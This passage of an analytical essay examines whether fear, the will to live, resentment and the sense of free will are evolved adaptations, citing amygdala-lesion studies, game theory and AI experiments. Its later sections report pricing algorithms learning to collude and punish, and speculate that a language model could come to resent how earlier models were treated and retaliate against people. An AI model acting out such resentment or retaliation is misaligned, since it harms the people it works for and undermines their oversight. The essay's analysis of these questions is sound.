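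Publication bias could explain the gap between 0.8 and 0.07. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, points out that hardly any published estimates of the effect are negative. If the true effect were 0.07, more than a third of experiments comparing two groups of 50 people would come out negative by chance, whereas almost none would if it were 0.8. So the missing negative results could mean either that the effect is large or that researchers didn't publish their failures. The large replication favours the second explanation. However, Roy Baumeister, a psychologist who has disputed terror management theory for decades, reports that his laboratory has found the effect over a dozen times.

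Another part of the theory has more support. *Registered Replication Report*, a project with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed that asking people to imagine their own death makes death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. These thoughts came most easily right away, whereas many terror management researchers had expected them to come more easily after a delay, once people stopped pushing them aside. But people can think about death when prompted without fearing it, and neither result is evidence of a general survival instinct.

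### The woman who was not afraid

Studying people with brain damage is a more direct way to find out whether the fear of danger and the wish to live have the same source. A patient known as S.M. lost her amygdala, an almond-shaped structure on each side of the brain, to a rare genetic disorder called Urbach-Wiethe disease. Her intelligence and memory are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her.

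S.M. had said for years that she hated snakes and spiders, so researchers took her to an exotic pet shop. She held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they might bite. Somebody also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and she explained her behaviour as curiosity.

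Feinstein and his colleagues also took her to a haunted house, where she walked ahead of a group of strangers and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear. Other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust, so she still felt other emotions. For three months, she rated her feelings several times a day when prompted by an electronic diary, and she consistently gave "afraid" and "scared" the lowest possible rating.

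She has also faced real danger. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* describes a night when a man in a park put a knife to her throat. She told him he would have to go through God's angels first, walked away when he let her go, and returned to the park the next day. She remembered feeling upset and angry after such events, but not afraid. According to Science News, she also wrote on questionnaires that she wasn't afraid of death.

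Yet S.M. keeps basic instincts of self-preservation, such as not stepping in front of a car or jumping off a cliff, according to Daniel Tranel, a neuropsychologist who has worked with her for many years and was interviewed for *No Fear* (Johnson, 2015). He thinks she learned about those dangers before the disease destroyed her amygdala around adolescence. She can also reason that walking into a den of drug smugglers would be unwise, but she doesn't act on that knowledge in the real situation.

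S.M.'s case suggests that a person can lose most of her fear and still have some concern for her life. It also suggests why selection would produce fear in animals that already want to live. A person who has to reason her way out of every danger will often act too late, or be too curious about a dangerous animal to keep away from it. However, the experiments didn't measure S.M.'s wish to live, so the evidence that it remains comes from Tranel's observations and her ordinary behaviour.

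Elizabeth Phelps, who studies emotion, told National Geographic that Feinstein's team had not been cautious enough. Her own patients with severe amygdala damage have trouble recognising fear in other people but do feel it in daily life. She suggested that the age at which the damage occurred might explain why S.M. differs from them. S.M. might also have exaggerated her fearlessness to match what the researchers expected, though Feinstein thinks this very unlikely because they never told her they were studying fear. S.M.'s brain abnormalities also extend beyond the amygdala, according to *Patient SM* from How Emotions Are Made.

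### Panic without an amygdala

Two years later, the same laboratory did frighten her. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) gave S.M. and a pair of twins with the same disease a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation that passes within about a minute. All three patients panicked, gasped and tried to remove their masks. Within seconds, S.M. was waving at hers and calling for help.

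All three patients with damaged amygdalas panicked, but only 3 of the 12 healthy volunteers did, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). The researchers suggested that a working amygdala may normally restrain panic. Confirming this would require more patients, because if 6 of these 15 people would have panicked regardless of amygdala damage, there is still a 20 in 455 chance, or about 4 per cent, that all three patients would be among them.

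While waiting for the test, many of the volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients stayed calm until they inhaled. The patients could therefore panic once their bodies signalled suffocation, but the prospect of it didn't frighten them. S.M. said she panicked because she had no idea what was going on (WYSO, 2013). This fits an alarm that goes off before the person has interpreted it.

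In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) retested the twins with a drug that acts like adrenaline and makes the heart race. Both became anxious, but only one had a panic attack. She reported severe breathlessness and choking, while her sister felt her heart pounding but no breathlessness. With only two patients, we can't be sure that breathlessness explains the difference, though it would fit the carbon dioxide result.

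An alarm that responds to carbon dioxide also misses some deadly dangers. Pilots who lose cabin pressure at high altitude can run dangerously short of oxygen and feel fine, or even cheerful, because they still breathe out carbon dioxide normally. They need training to recognise the danger, though a general instinct for survival ought to respond to any threat the person knows about. Kirkpatrick and Navarrete's view explains the failure better, because our ancestors often faced suffocation in which carbon dioxide built up, but were never exposed to high-altitude flight.

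### Desires that give a reason to live

The suffocation alarm makes a person fight for air, but it doesn't explain why someone breathing comfortably would want to live another ten years. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave one explanation in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He observed that many desires are conditional on being alive. People want food and freedom from toothache while they are alive, but these desires don't help them decide whether to go on living, because death would also end the hunger and the toothache.

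Williams called a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. Suppose a woman wants to finish a novel, and her desire isn't conditional on her being alive next year. Since nobody else can write the novel, her desire gives her a reason to stay alive.

This resembles the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep existing, and it has the same limitation. A father who wants his children to be safe usually has a reason to live, but that desire could also lead him to die for them.

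Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos 42 years old for three centuries. By the end nothing interests her, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams concluded that an endless life would become unbearable, because anyone who kept the same character would eventually run out of categorical desires. Some philosophers object that pleasures such as music and friendship can stay attractive when they recur. Williams's account of why people want to live *now* doesn't depend on who is right about endless life.

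He accepted that, besides having reasons to live, humans have a drive to keep going that doesn't depend on those reasons, and he thought humanity would wither if this drive weren't stronger than the reasons people can see. But he thought that once a person seriously asks whether to go on, the bare desire to stay alive isn't enough to settle the question without a desire for something else.

### The will to live in old age

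Very old people are a good test of this account, because many have finished their projects and outlived their friends. If Williams is right, those who want to live longer should mostly have something they want to do or see. *Do You Want to Live to Be 100?* (2016) reports a survey by Helena Karppinen and her colleagues of people aged 75 and over who lived at home in Helsinki. About a third wanted to reach 100, often on condition that they stayed healthy. They mentioned curiosity about the future, things still to do and the lives of their children and grandchildren. Those who didn't want to live that long feared illness, loneliness, a meaningless life or becoming a burden.

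These answers fit Williams's account well. Even the fear of becoming a burden fits, because it expresses a concern for other people that can count against living. But people may have invented these reasons to justify a wish they would have had anyway, and interviews can't rule that out.

Poor health also weakens the wish to live less than younger people might expect. In *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), Joel Tsevat and his colleagues asked 414 patients how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health, and about two thirds would give up at most one month out of twelve. Their reluctance could come from an evolved attachment to life, but it could also come from more specific motives, such as wanting to spend time with their grandchildren.

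Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues had 168 people with terminal cancer rate their will to live twice a day, and reported in *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999) that it rose and fell considerably. It tended to be weaker when patients were depressed, anxious or short of breath. Breathlessness sets off the struggle for air, so if that struggle and the will to live came from one instinct, we would expect them to rise together.

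### Tibetan monastics and the end of the self

Beliefs might also change how people feel about dying. Buddhist philosophers teach that there is no lasting self, and that people who understand this have no reason to fear death. The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested the idea on Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

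The researchers first asked 520 people about the self. Of these, the monastics most firmly denied that a core self persists through life, and all of them expected to have no psychological connection with the person they would be in five years. When asked what helped them cope with death, 95 per cent of the monastics chose the thought that no self stays the same anyway.

Nichols and colleagues then gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items were about self-annihilation, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". In another task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and had the only dose of a drug that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, whom it might help for as little as a month or for more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many would keep the drug however long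 it might help the stranger.

| Group | Belief in a core self (1 to 7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1 to 7) | Would always keep the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not tested |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not tested |
| Hindus in India | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

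The monastics, who most firmly denied having a lasting self, feared self-annihilation the most. This was the opposite of what Nichols and colleagues had predicted and of what Buddhist doctrine recommends. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, averaged only 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation. But the monastics' overall fear of death on the questionnaire was similar to that of most other groups.

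Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still felt like lasting selves, because remembering the past and imagining the future give people that feeling whatever they believe. Their training may have removed only their belief in a self that survives death, in which case dying would seem to end the only self they still felt they had. Buddhist thinkers also distinguish between a belief in the self, which argument can remove, and an innate grasping at the self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

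The doctrine itself may not have increased their fear. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to deny a core self, and their fear of self-annihilation was no higher than that of Hindus or Americans. People who worry about death might be more likely to enter a monastery, or a life of studying impermanence might keep death in mind. As for the drug, Nichols and colleagues raise the possibility that monastics consider their lives especially useful to others. Wanting to keep helping others would be a categorical desire in Williams's sense, and it doesn't require a lasting self.

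### Alarm, dread and the wish to live

The struggle for air looks more clearly like an evolved alarm than any other part of human self-preservation. It responds to a particular bodily signal, overwhelms people who expected to feel nothing, and can operate without the amygdala. Fear of snakes, heights and attackers also seems to depend on evolved mechanisms, though experience has more influence on what triggers it. S.M. lost most of that fear but kept the suffocation alarm, which would be surprising if both came from one instinct.

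It is harder to tell where the dread of not existing comes from. The monastics' answers suggest that it doesn't simply follow from what people believe about the self, but they don't show that it is an adaptation. It could be a by-product of older alarm responses that people learn to connect with the idea of death.

The lasting wish to live seems to depend on other goals much more than immediate reactions such as pain and fear do. Old people explain the wish by what they still want to do and see, and it can weaken while those reactions remain intact. Many of the goals may come from selection, as a parent's attachment to a child probably does. A grandmother who wants to live until a grandchild's wedding may therefore owe that wish to evolution without having an instinct for survival as such.

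## Is resentment an adaptation, or a strategy that any reasoner could find?

S.M. was not afraid of the man who put a knife to her throat, but she remembered feeling angry after such events. She had lost most of her fear but not her anger, so the two may need separate explanations. Many evolutionary psychologists think anger evolved because it makes other people treat the angry person better. But an intelligent agent that did not evolve might also work out that retaliating improves other people's behaviour, and it could then retaliate without feeling resentment.

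### Resentment, anger and calculated punishment

The philosopher P. F. Strawson put resentment at the centre of debates about responsibility in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". He used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the good will, ill will or indifference of others. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a passenger on a crowded bus who is in great pain because somebody stepped on her toe. The pain is the same whether the other person lost his balance or stamped on her toe, but she has a reason to resent him only if he stamped on it.

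Resentment is the response of the person wronged. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about the lecture, explains that indignation is the response to how somebody treats a third person, and guilt is the response to one's own ill will. Frustration and disappointment don't belong to this family, because a late train can cause them. Anger is broader than resentment, since people also get angry with objects such as printers. Revenge and punishment are actions. Many people resent an injury for years without taking revenge, and a judge can punish a driver without feeling anything towards him.

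Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with the objective attitude, in which we regard someone as a problem to manage, treat or train. He remarked that we may fight such a person but can't quarrel with him, a point discussed in the Open University's guide to the lecture. An agent that took only the objective attitude could still retaliate to deter further harm, much as a farmer electrifies a fence to deter animals.

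Strawson thought that people could not simply argue themselves out of reactive attitudes such as resentment. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some readers think he meant that giving up these attitudes is psychologically impossible, while others think he meant that nobody can criticise the whole practice of blame using ideas that belong to it. McKenna and Russell quote a later passage in which he traced the attitudes to our "natural commitment to social existence", but he did not say that natural selection produced this commitment. We have to look at what resentment does to find out where it came from.

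### How a bad temper can pay

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can make threats believable. Robert Frank, another economist, developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Suppose a thief can take something worth 4 from a victim, who can then retaliate. If she does, she loses 1 more and the thief loses 6, but she doesn't get back what he took.

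Once a theft is over, retaliation only adds to the victim's losses. If she cares about nothing beyond this encounter, she will let the thief go, and a thief who knows this will rob her. A resentful victim will retaliate anyway, so a thief who can tell she is resentful will stay away.

| Victim | What happens | Result for the thief | Result for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly calm | Theft, no retaliation | 4 | −4 |
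| Visibly resentful | No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Resentful but looks calm | Theft and retaliation | 4 − 6 = −2 | −4 − 1 = −5 |

A calm victim can expect to lose 4. A victim with a temper loses nothing if thieves notice it and 5 if they don't. If they notice it with probability q, she can expect to lose 5 × (1 − q), so she does better than the calm victim as long as q is more than one fifth.

Collins's *46 Emotions* describes anger the same way, as a commitment to punish even when doing so also hurts the punisher. But if calm people could look furious whenever they liked, thieves would soon ignore furious looks. Frank therefore stressed signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as involuntary facial expressions.

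### Whether selection would keep the temper

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out the general conditions in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, individuals meet at random in pairs and play a game. Their preferences determine how they act, but the material results determine how many copies they leave. What can last depends on whether they can see each other's preferences:

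- If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient. No other way of playing, if everybody adopted it, would leave more copies on average.
- If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. No individual could leave more copies by acting differently while everyone else carried on as before.

A population in which thieves steal and victims retaliate fails both conditions, because each theft destroys 7 in total and each victim would do better to let the thief go. A population in which everybody would retaliate, and so nobody steals, meets both conditions, because people lose nothing by being ready to retaliate until somebody steals. A population in which victims don't resist also meets them, because each theft only moves 4 from one person to another. Resentment has the advantage over not resisting when others can see it, because an openly resentful newcomer among calm victims keeps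 the 4 that her neighbours lose.

Resentment is much less likely to persist when it is hidden. Let r be the share of victims who are resentful, and suppose thieves know r but can't tell who is who. Robbing a stranger brings a thief 4 − 6r on average, so thieves lose on average once r is above two thirds. This deters theft against everyone, including the calm people, who contribute nothing to the deterrent. But when a reckless thief strikes anyway, a resentful victim loses 5 and a calm one loses 4. Selection therefore slowly reduces the share of resentful people until theft is worthwhile again.

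Real tempers are partly visible. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that their conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. But even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilize some inefficient equilibria that would otherwise last. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, found that a signal that carries almost no information about the opponent doesn't have this effect, however often it appears. In these models, then, a rare but unmistakable display of temper can destabilize an equilibrium that constant, vague hints would leave in place.

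This mathematics shows that selection could favour a visible disposition to retaliate even at a loss, and that disposition could take the form of resentment. But the mathematics does not model feelings, so psychologists would have to test whether human anger is such a disposition.

### What makes people angry

*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) tested a theory that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment. The theory's main concept is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare compared with their own. Someone with a ratio of 1/2 towards you would make you lose up to twice as much as they gain, but no more. On this theory, people get angry when somebody's behaviour reveals a lower ratio towards them than they feel entitled to.

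In one experiment, participants imagined missing their bus because a classmate pushed in front of them at a pay phone. They then learned that the call had saved the classmate's winning lottery ticket, which was worth $1,000 for half of the American participants and $5 for the other half. If missing the bus is as bad as losing $20, a classmate who pushed in for $5 gave you at most a quarter of the weight he gave himself (5/20), whereas one who did it for $1,000 might care about you as much as he does about himself.

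The participants' anger followed this logic. They were angrier about the $5 ticket, although the classmate with the $1,000 ticket came out much further ahead of them. Equity theory, which traces anger to unequal outcomes, predicts the opposite. Sell and colleagues found the same pattern in Australia, Romania, India and Turkey. The difference between the two groups ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to 1.15 in the United States.

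They also visited the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and have no police in their villages. The women imagined that a visitor had taken their cooking pot without asking, and were less angry if she had used it to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than for her own husband. The men imagined that somebody had borrowed their chainsaw, either to clear a tree that blocked the truck home or to cut firewood. The reason made no significant difference to the men's anger. Sell and colleagues suggest that firewood is too valuable to the Shuar to count as a small benefit, though they call this speculative. So they overstate the evidence for this prediction when they say the pattern held in all six societies.

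In another set of experiments, people imagined that a prankster had put a banana slug in their lunch. (In Romania, where people don't know banana slugs, the prankster used a cockroach.) Participants judged that they would be angrier if he had known whose lunch it was. This fits Strawson's account well, because the slug is equally disgusting either way, but the prank shows what he thinks of the victim only if he knew who the victim was.

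These experiments describe well what makes people angry, but they are weaker evidence of where anger came from. A person who had learned from experience that inconsiderate people cause trouble would look for the same clues, and so would a calculating agent that wanted to predict how others would treat it. Sell and colleagues cite earlier research that gives more direct evidence of an inherited basis. It found that children born blind made normal angry faces.

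### Strength, beauty and anger

A more distinctive prediction is that people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (Sell, Tooby and Cosmides, 2009) reasoned that stronger men can do more damage in a fight and that attractive people have more benefits to withhold. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises the results from American students. Men with stronger upper bodies were more prone to anger, had fought more and felt entitled to more. Among women, attractiveness rather than strength was associated with anger and entitlement. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, people rated their stronger companions as angrier.

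Sell conceded in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* that strong men may simply have learned that anger works for them. So he and his colleagues also asked about war, where one man's strength doesn't affect the outcome. Stronger men were more in favour of military force. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides took this as a sign that anger still works as it did in small ancestral groups. But a man who learned on the playground that force settles arguments might apply that lesson to foreign policy, so the result doesn't rule out learning.

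Later tests have given mixed results. In *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression* (2020), Tybur, Molho and colleagues measured the grip, chest strength and biceps of students at a Dutch university. The students also read about a man at a party who ruined a jacket by flicking cigarette ash onto it. Neither their strength nor their attractiveness was related to how angry they felt. Tybur and colleagues cite several earlier papers that support the link, including *Anthropometric correlates of human anger* (Price, Dunn and colleagues, 2012), which used a three-dimensional body scanner. They also cite a 2019 study of Scottish and German samples that found no link between men's formidability and their proneness to anger. With only 92 men in the Dutch sample, Tybur and colleagues could easily have missed a weak relationship among men, but they should have detected a strong one.

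Their other results support a distinction between resentment and indignation. Students felt angrier when the ruined jacket was their own, and more disgusted when it belonged to someone else. Anger went with wanting to confront the man, which is risky but may stop him, while disgust went with wanting to gossip about him or exclude him.

### Revenge and forgiveness

If resentment evolved to deter people, it should fade when continuing would do the resentful person too much harm. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that people have separate evolved systems for retaliating and for repairing relationships. In their view, revenge exists because aggressors and onlookers learned not to exploit people who took it. They reject the common view that revenge is a disorder that forgiveness cures, although it plays a part in 10 to 20 per cent of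 homicides worldwide.

Retaliation can also end a useful relationship. Suppose the thief in the earlier example is a neighbour whose future help is worth 10 to the victim. If revenge ends the friendship, she loses 11 by taking it rather than 1. McCullough and colleagues therefore expect people to forgive when the relationship is valuable and the risk of another injury is low. They also explain that parents put up with tantrums because a tantrum, though a real burden, doesn't show less regard than parents expect from a toddler.

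They define revenge by this deterrent function. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom they quote, defined it by its motive, as an attempt to make people suffer *because* they made the avenger suffer. The definitions are compatible, because avengers may want only to see the offender suffer, and this desire may exist because it deterred people in the past, just as the desire for sweetness exists because sweet foods provide calories.

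Several critics replied in the same journal. O'Connor and Adams (2012), in *Affective antecedents of revenge*, objected that people take revenge more from emotion than from deliberate decisions. But an emotion can produce the same behaviour as a calculation without anyone calculating, so the objection would be a problem only if McCullough and colleagues thought that avengers consciously calculate. In their response to critics, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak warned against confusing the immediate cause of a behaviour with the reason it evolved. *Pathways to abnormal revenge and forgiveness* (2013) argues that revenge can go beyond what is useful because people misread a situation or because the system itself breaks down. That is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a damaging feud could count either as a failure of the system or as evidence against the theory.

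The effect of apologies is more informative. Sell and colleagues note that a sincere apology usually ends anger even when the offender offers no compensation. A calculating agent would also value an apology, but only as a sign of how the offender will behave in future. But people often want one from somebody they will never meet again, or from a dying parent. They seem to want the other person to regard them differently, and Strawson thought resentment was about how others regard us.

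### Chimpanzees that punish thieves

Chimpanzees retaliate too, though they can't explain why. *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007), by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table, so that another chimpanzee lost the food on it. Chimpanzees did this far more often when the other had stolen their food than when a human had taken it and given it to the other. Their loss was the same in both cases, so they were reacting to the theft itself.

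In a 2012 experiment by Katrin Riedl with the same three researchers, chimpanzees did not punish a thief who had robbed another chimpanzee. They appear to feel something like resentment when they are robbed, but not indignation when others are. Since chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, retaliation against thieves may be older than the human species. However, captive chimpanzees also have many chances to learn that retaliation works.

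The evidence that animals object to unfairness has weakened. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to swap tokens for cucumber. The monkeys often refused the cucumber, or wouldn't hand over the token, after they saw a partner get a grape for the same work. Many people took this as an early form of the human sense of fairness. But a monkey that has just seen a grape may reject cucumber because it was hoping for a grape, whether or not another monkey got one.

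In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues combined data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence that animals reject food because another animal has something better. In a 2017 experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees rejected poor food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did, and the presence of a partner who got better food made no difference. Engelmann's team concluded that the chimpanzees refused because they were disappointed in the person, who could have treated them better. If so, the refusals are poor evidence of a sense of fairness and are closer to resentment.

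### What a calculating agent would do

An agent that never evolved and feels nothing would still retaliate in many situations. In the earlier example of a theft worth 4, if one act of retaliation would stop the thief from ever returning, and p is the chance that he would otherwise come back once, then retaliating saves the agent 4p on average and loses it 1. The agent should retaliate whenever p is above one quarter, and to decide this it needs to know only how the thief is likely to respond.

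This reasoning fails if everybody knows when the encounters will end. If a thief will visit exactly ten times, the agent has no reason to retaliate after the tenth theft, so the thief will steal on that visit however the agent responded to the ninth. Retaliating after the ninth therefore achieves nothing either, and the same argument applies to every earlier visit. The economist Reinhard Selten described this problem in 1978. In papers published in 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt can solve it. If the thief thinks the agent might be vengeful, even a calm agent gains by acting vengefully in the early visits to keep the thief unsure.

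A reasoner can thus discover that seeming resentful is useful. Collins quotes Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", a plan to make the North Vietnamese believe he might do anything to end the war. North Vietnam did not give in, which illustrates the problem with pretending.

A reasoner that could change its own preferences might go further and make itself truly resentful, as long as others could see the change and knew it was permanent. In the first example, this would save it 4. The change might be easier for software than for people, because software can sometimes show others its code. Resentment would then have begun as an instrumental goal and become a final one, without natural selection. But a narrow rule, such as "always retaliate against theft", could give the agent the same protection without making it care what the thief thought of it.

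Humans often punish when they have nothing to gain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down £2 out of £10 in a single anonymous game gives up £2 to deprive a stranger of £8. Alan Sanfey and colleagues reported in 2003 that people rejected unfair offers more often when they came from a person than when they came from a computer. A player who cared only about money would accept unfair offers from either, and one who objected only to unequal shares would reject them equally often. People appear to care who is treating them badly, though they may also be following habits from daily life, where most encounters are neither anonymous nor one-off.

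### Algorithms that learn to punish

Computer programs can retaliate without resentment. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's previous move. A person wrote that rule, but algorithms can also find strategies that punish defection without a person specifying them.

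*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, provides strong evidence that an agent can learn to retaliate without feeling resentment. The researchers had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and rewarded them only for profit. The algorithms learned to keep prices high. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms had learned to punish and then resume cooperation, although they had no evolved emotions and had not been trained on stories about revenge.

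Designers can also build in something closer to a grievance. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues had learning agents gather apples that grew back only if enough were left. Agents rewarded only for their own apples tended to strip the orchard. The researchers gave other agents an extra penalty for having less than the rest, and some of these learned to use a beam that temporarily removed players who took too many apples, which protected the apples for everybody. The researchers built in the penalty, but the agents learned to punish others on their own.

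### Language models in repeated games

Language models are a less clear case because their training text discusses both game theory and grudges. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had models play ten-round games against one another and against simple strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played an unforgiving strategy. If its opponent defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 kept defecting until the end.

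This looks like a grudge, but defecting is also the most profitable choice against an opponent who will cooperate regardless. GPT-4 may also have been following a textbook strategy called grim trigger, which is to defect in every round after the other player's first defection. It became more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes. A resentful person would react the same way, since a mistake doesn't show ill will, but so would a calculating agent, since a mistake is weaker evidence of what the other player will do in future rounds.

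Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros compared models from several companies in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. When a game was likely to end soon, Gemini cooperated much less, as a calculating player would. These large differences suggest that training influences retaliation more than intelligence does. Developers have since replaced all these models, and their successors may play differently.

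### Could a model come to resent its treatment?

Resentment in a language model could be mimicry rather than a product of selection or strategy, since human writing is full of servants who turn on cruel masters. In Anthropic's video *A philosopher answers questions about AI* (2025), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company who works on Claude's character, raised the related concern that future models will learn how people treated earlier ones, including whether people tried to do the right thing when they were unsure if a model's welfare mattered.

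Her point is about what models will learn, and a model could know that people treated its predecessors badly without resenting it. But if the model had also learned the human pattern of responding to ill will, that knowledge could trigger the pattern. The result might be more dangerous in some situations than calculated retaliation, because a calculating system stops when it has nothing left to gain, whereas many avengers in human stories continue until they have ruined themselves.

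## Attitudes to free will: feeling free, holding others responsible, and wanting to choose

A bus passenger who resents a man for stamping on her toe assumes that he could have kept his foot still. People assume something similar about themselves when they deliberate, since nobody weighs up two dinners while believing that only one is possible. Most people also dislike having somebody else choose for them.

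"Belief in free will" can refer to feeling free when deciding, holding others responsible for their actions, or wanting to make one's own choices. These attitudes may have different origins, and a person can have one without another. A prisoner choosing between two dinners may feel free but want far more choice. A philosopher who thinks nobody is responsible for anything may still want to choose what to wear.

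These attitudes need explaining whether or not people really have free will, which is a separate dispute. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including decisions. Compatibilists think a decision can be free even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

### Why a planner treats its options as open

Suppose a route-finding program has to choose between a motorway that takes 30 minutes and a coast road that takes 40. It calculates both times and picks the faster road. The program is deterministic, and anyone who has read its code and the map knows that it will pick the motorway. But the program can't skip the coast road on the grounds that it won't take it, because it determines which road to take by comparing the two. Until it has compared them, it has to treat both as roads it could take.

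In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, made this idea precise. He pictured the world as a set of simple machines that send one another signals. To find out what a machine *can* do, he imagined cutting its output wires and asked what would happen if other signals went down them. One of his examples amounts to a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. One machine is about to add 2. If it added 1 instead, the counter would show 1, so the machine can make the counter show 1, but it won't. Another machine can also add to the counter, but it can't make the counter show 1, because the first machine will add 2.

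What a person can do depends on where we draw the line between him and the rest of the world. If we draw it at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we draw it at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned how. If we draw it at the point where he makes decisions, he can't dial the president's private number unless he knows it. McCarthy thought each meaning of "can" was useful for some purpose. He concluded that a program that decides by reasoning should consider itself able to do whatever some sequence of its outputs would achieve, because it hasn't yet computed which sequence it will produce.

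McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, proposed that an agent exercises free will when it works out the consequences of several actions and then takes the action whose consequences it prefers. On this definition, a chess program that looks ahead has a little free will, but a program that finds the same moves in a table has none. McCarthy doubted that animals often compare consequences, and he suggested a test for apes. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf, and six baffles deflect the prize either to the ape or to a rival. If an ape practised with 32 of the baffles' 64 possible settings and then succeeded with the rest without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

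McCarthy thought that human free will had evolved and that engineers would have to design something similar into useful robots. Both claims can be true if treating options as open is part of planning. Selection may have favoured ancestors who could plan, and the sense of having open options may have been a by-product. But the route-finding program plans without representing itself as free. McCarthy distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them, and he thought the chess programs of his day had choices without knowing it.

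### A decider that does the opposite

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that an agent that can think about itself can't, in general, know what it will decide until it has decided. He uses this to try to explain why such an agent would also feel free.

Imagine a diner who always does the opposite of what she hears she will do. If the waiter announces that she will order soup, she orders salad, and if he announces salad, she orders soup. He can't announce a correct prediction however well he knows her brain, though he could write one on a card and hide it. Lloyd's argument has the decider run the prediction method herself, so that nobody can hide the result from her:

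1. Computers can in principle simulate the known laws of physics, so they can simulate any physical decider. We can therefore treat a way of deciding as a program that answers yes or no to a problem.
2. Suppose some method could always work out in advance what any decider would answer.
3. Somebody could then build a contrary decider that applies this method to itself and gives the opposite answer.
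4. If the method predicts yes, the contrary decider answers no. If it predicts no, the contrary decider answers yes.
5. The method is wrong either way, so no such method exists.

The table shows the mathematical version of this for three deciders and three problems.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

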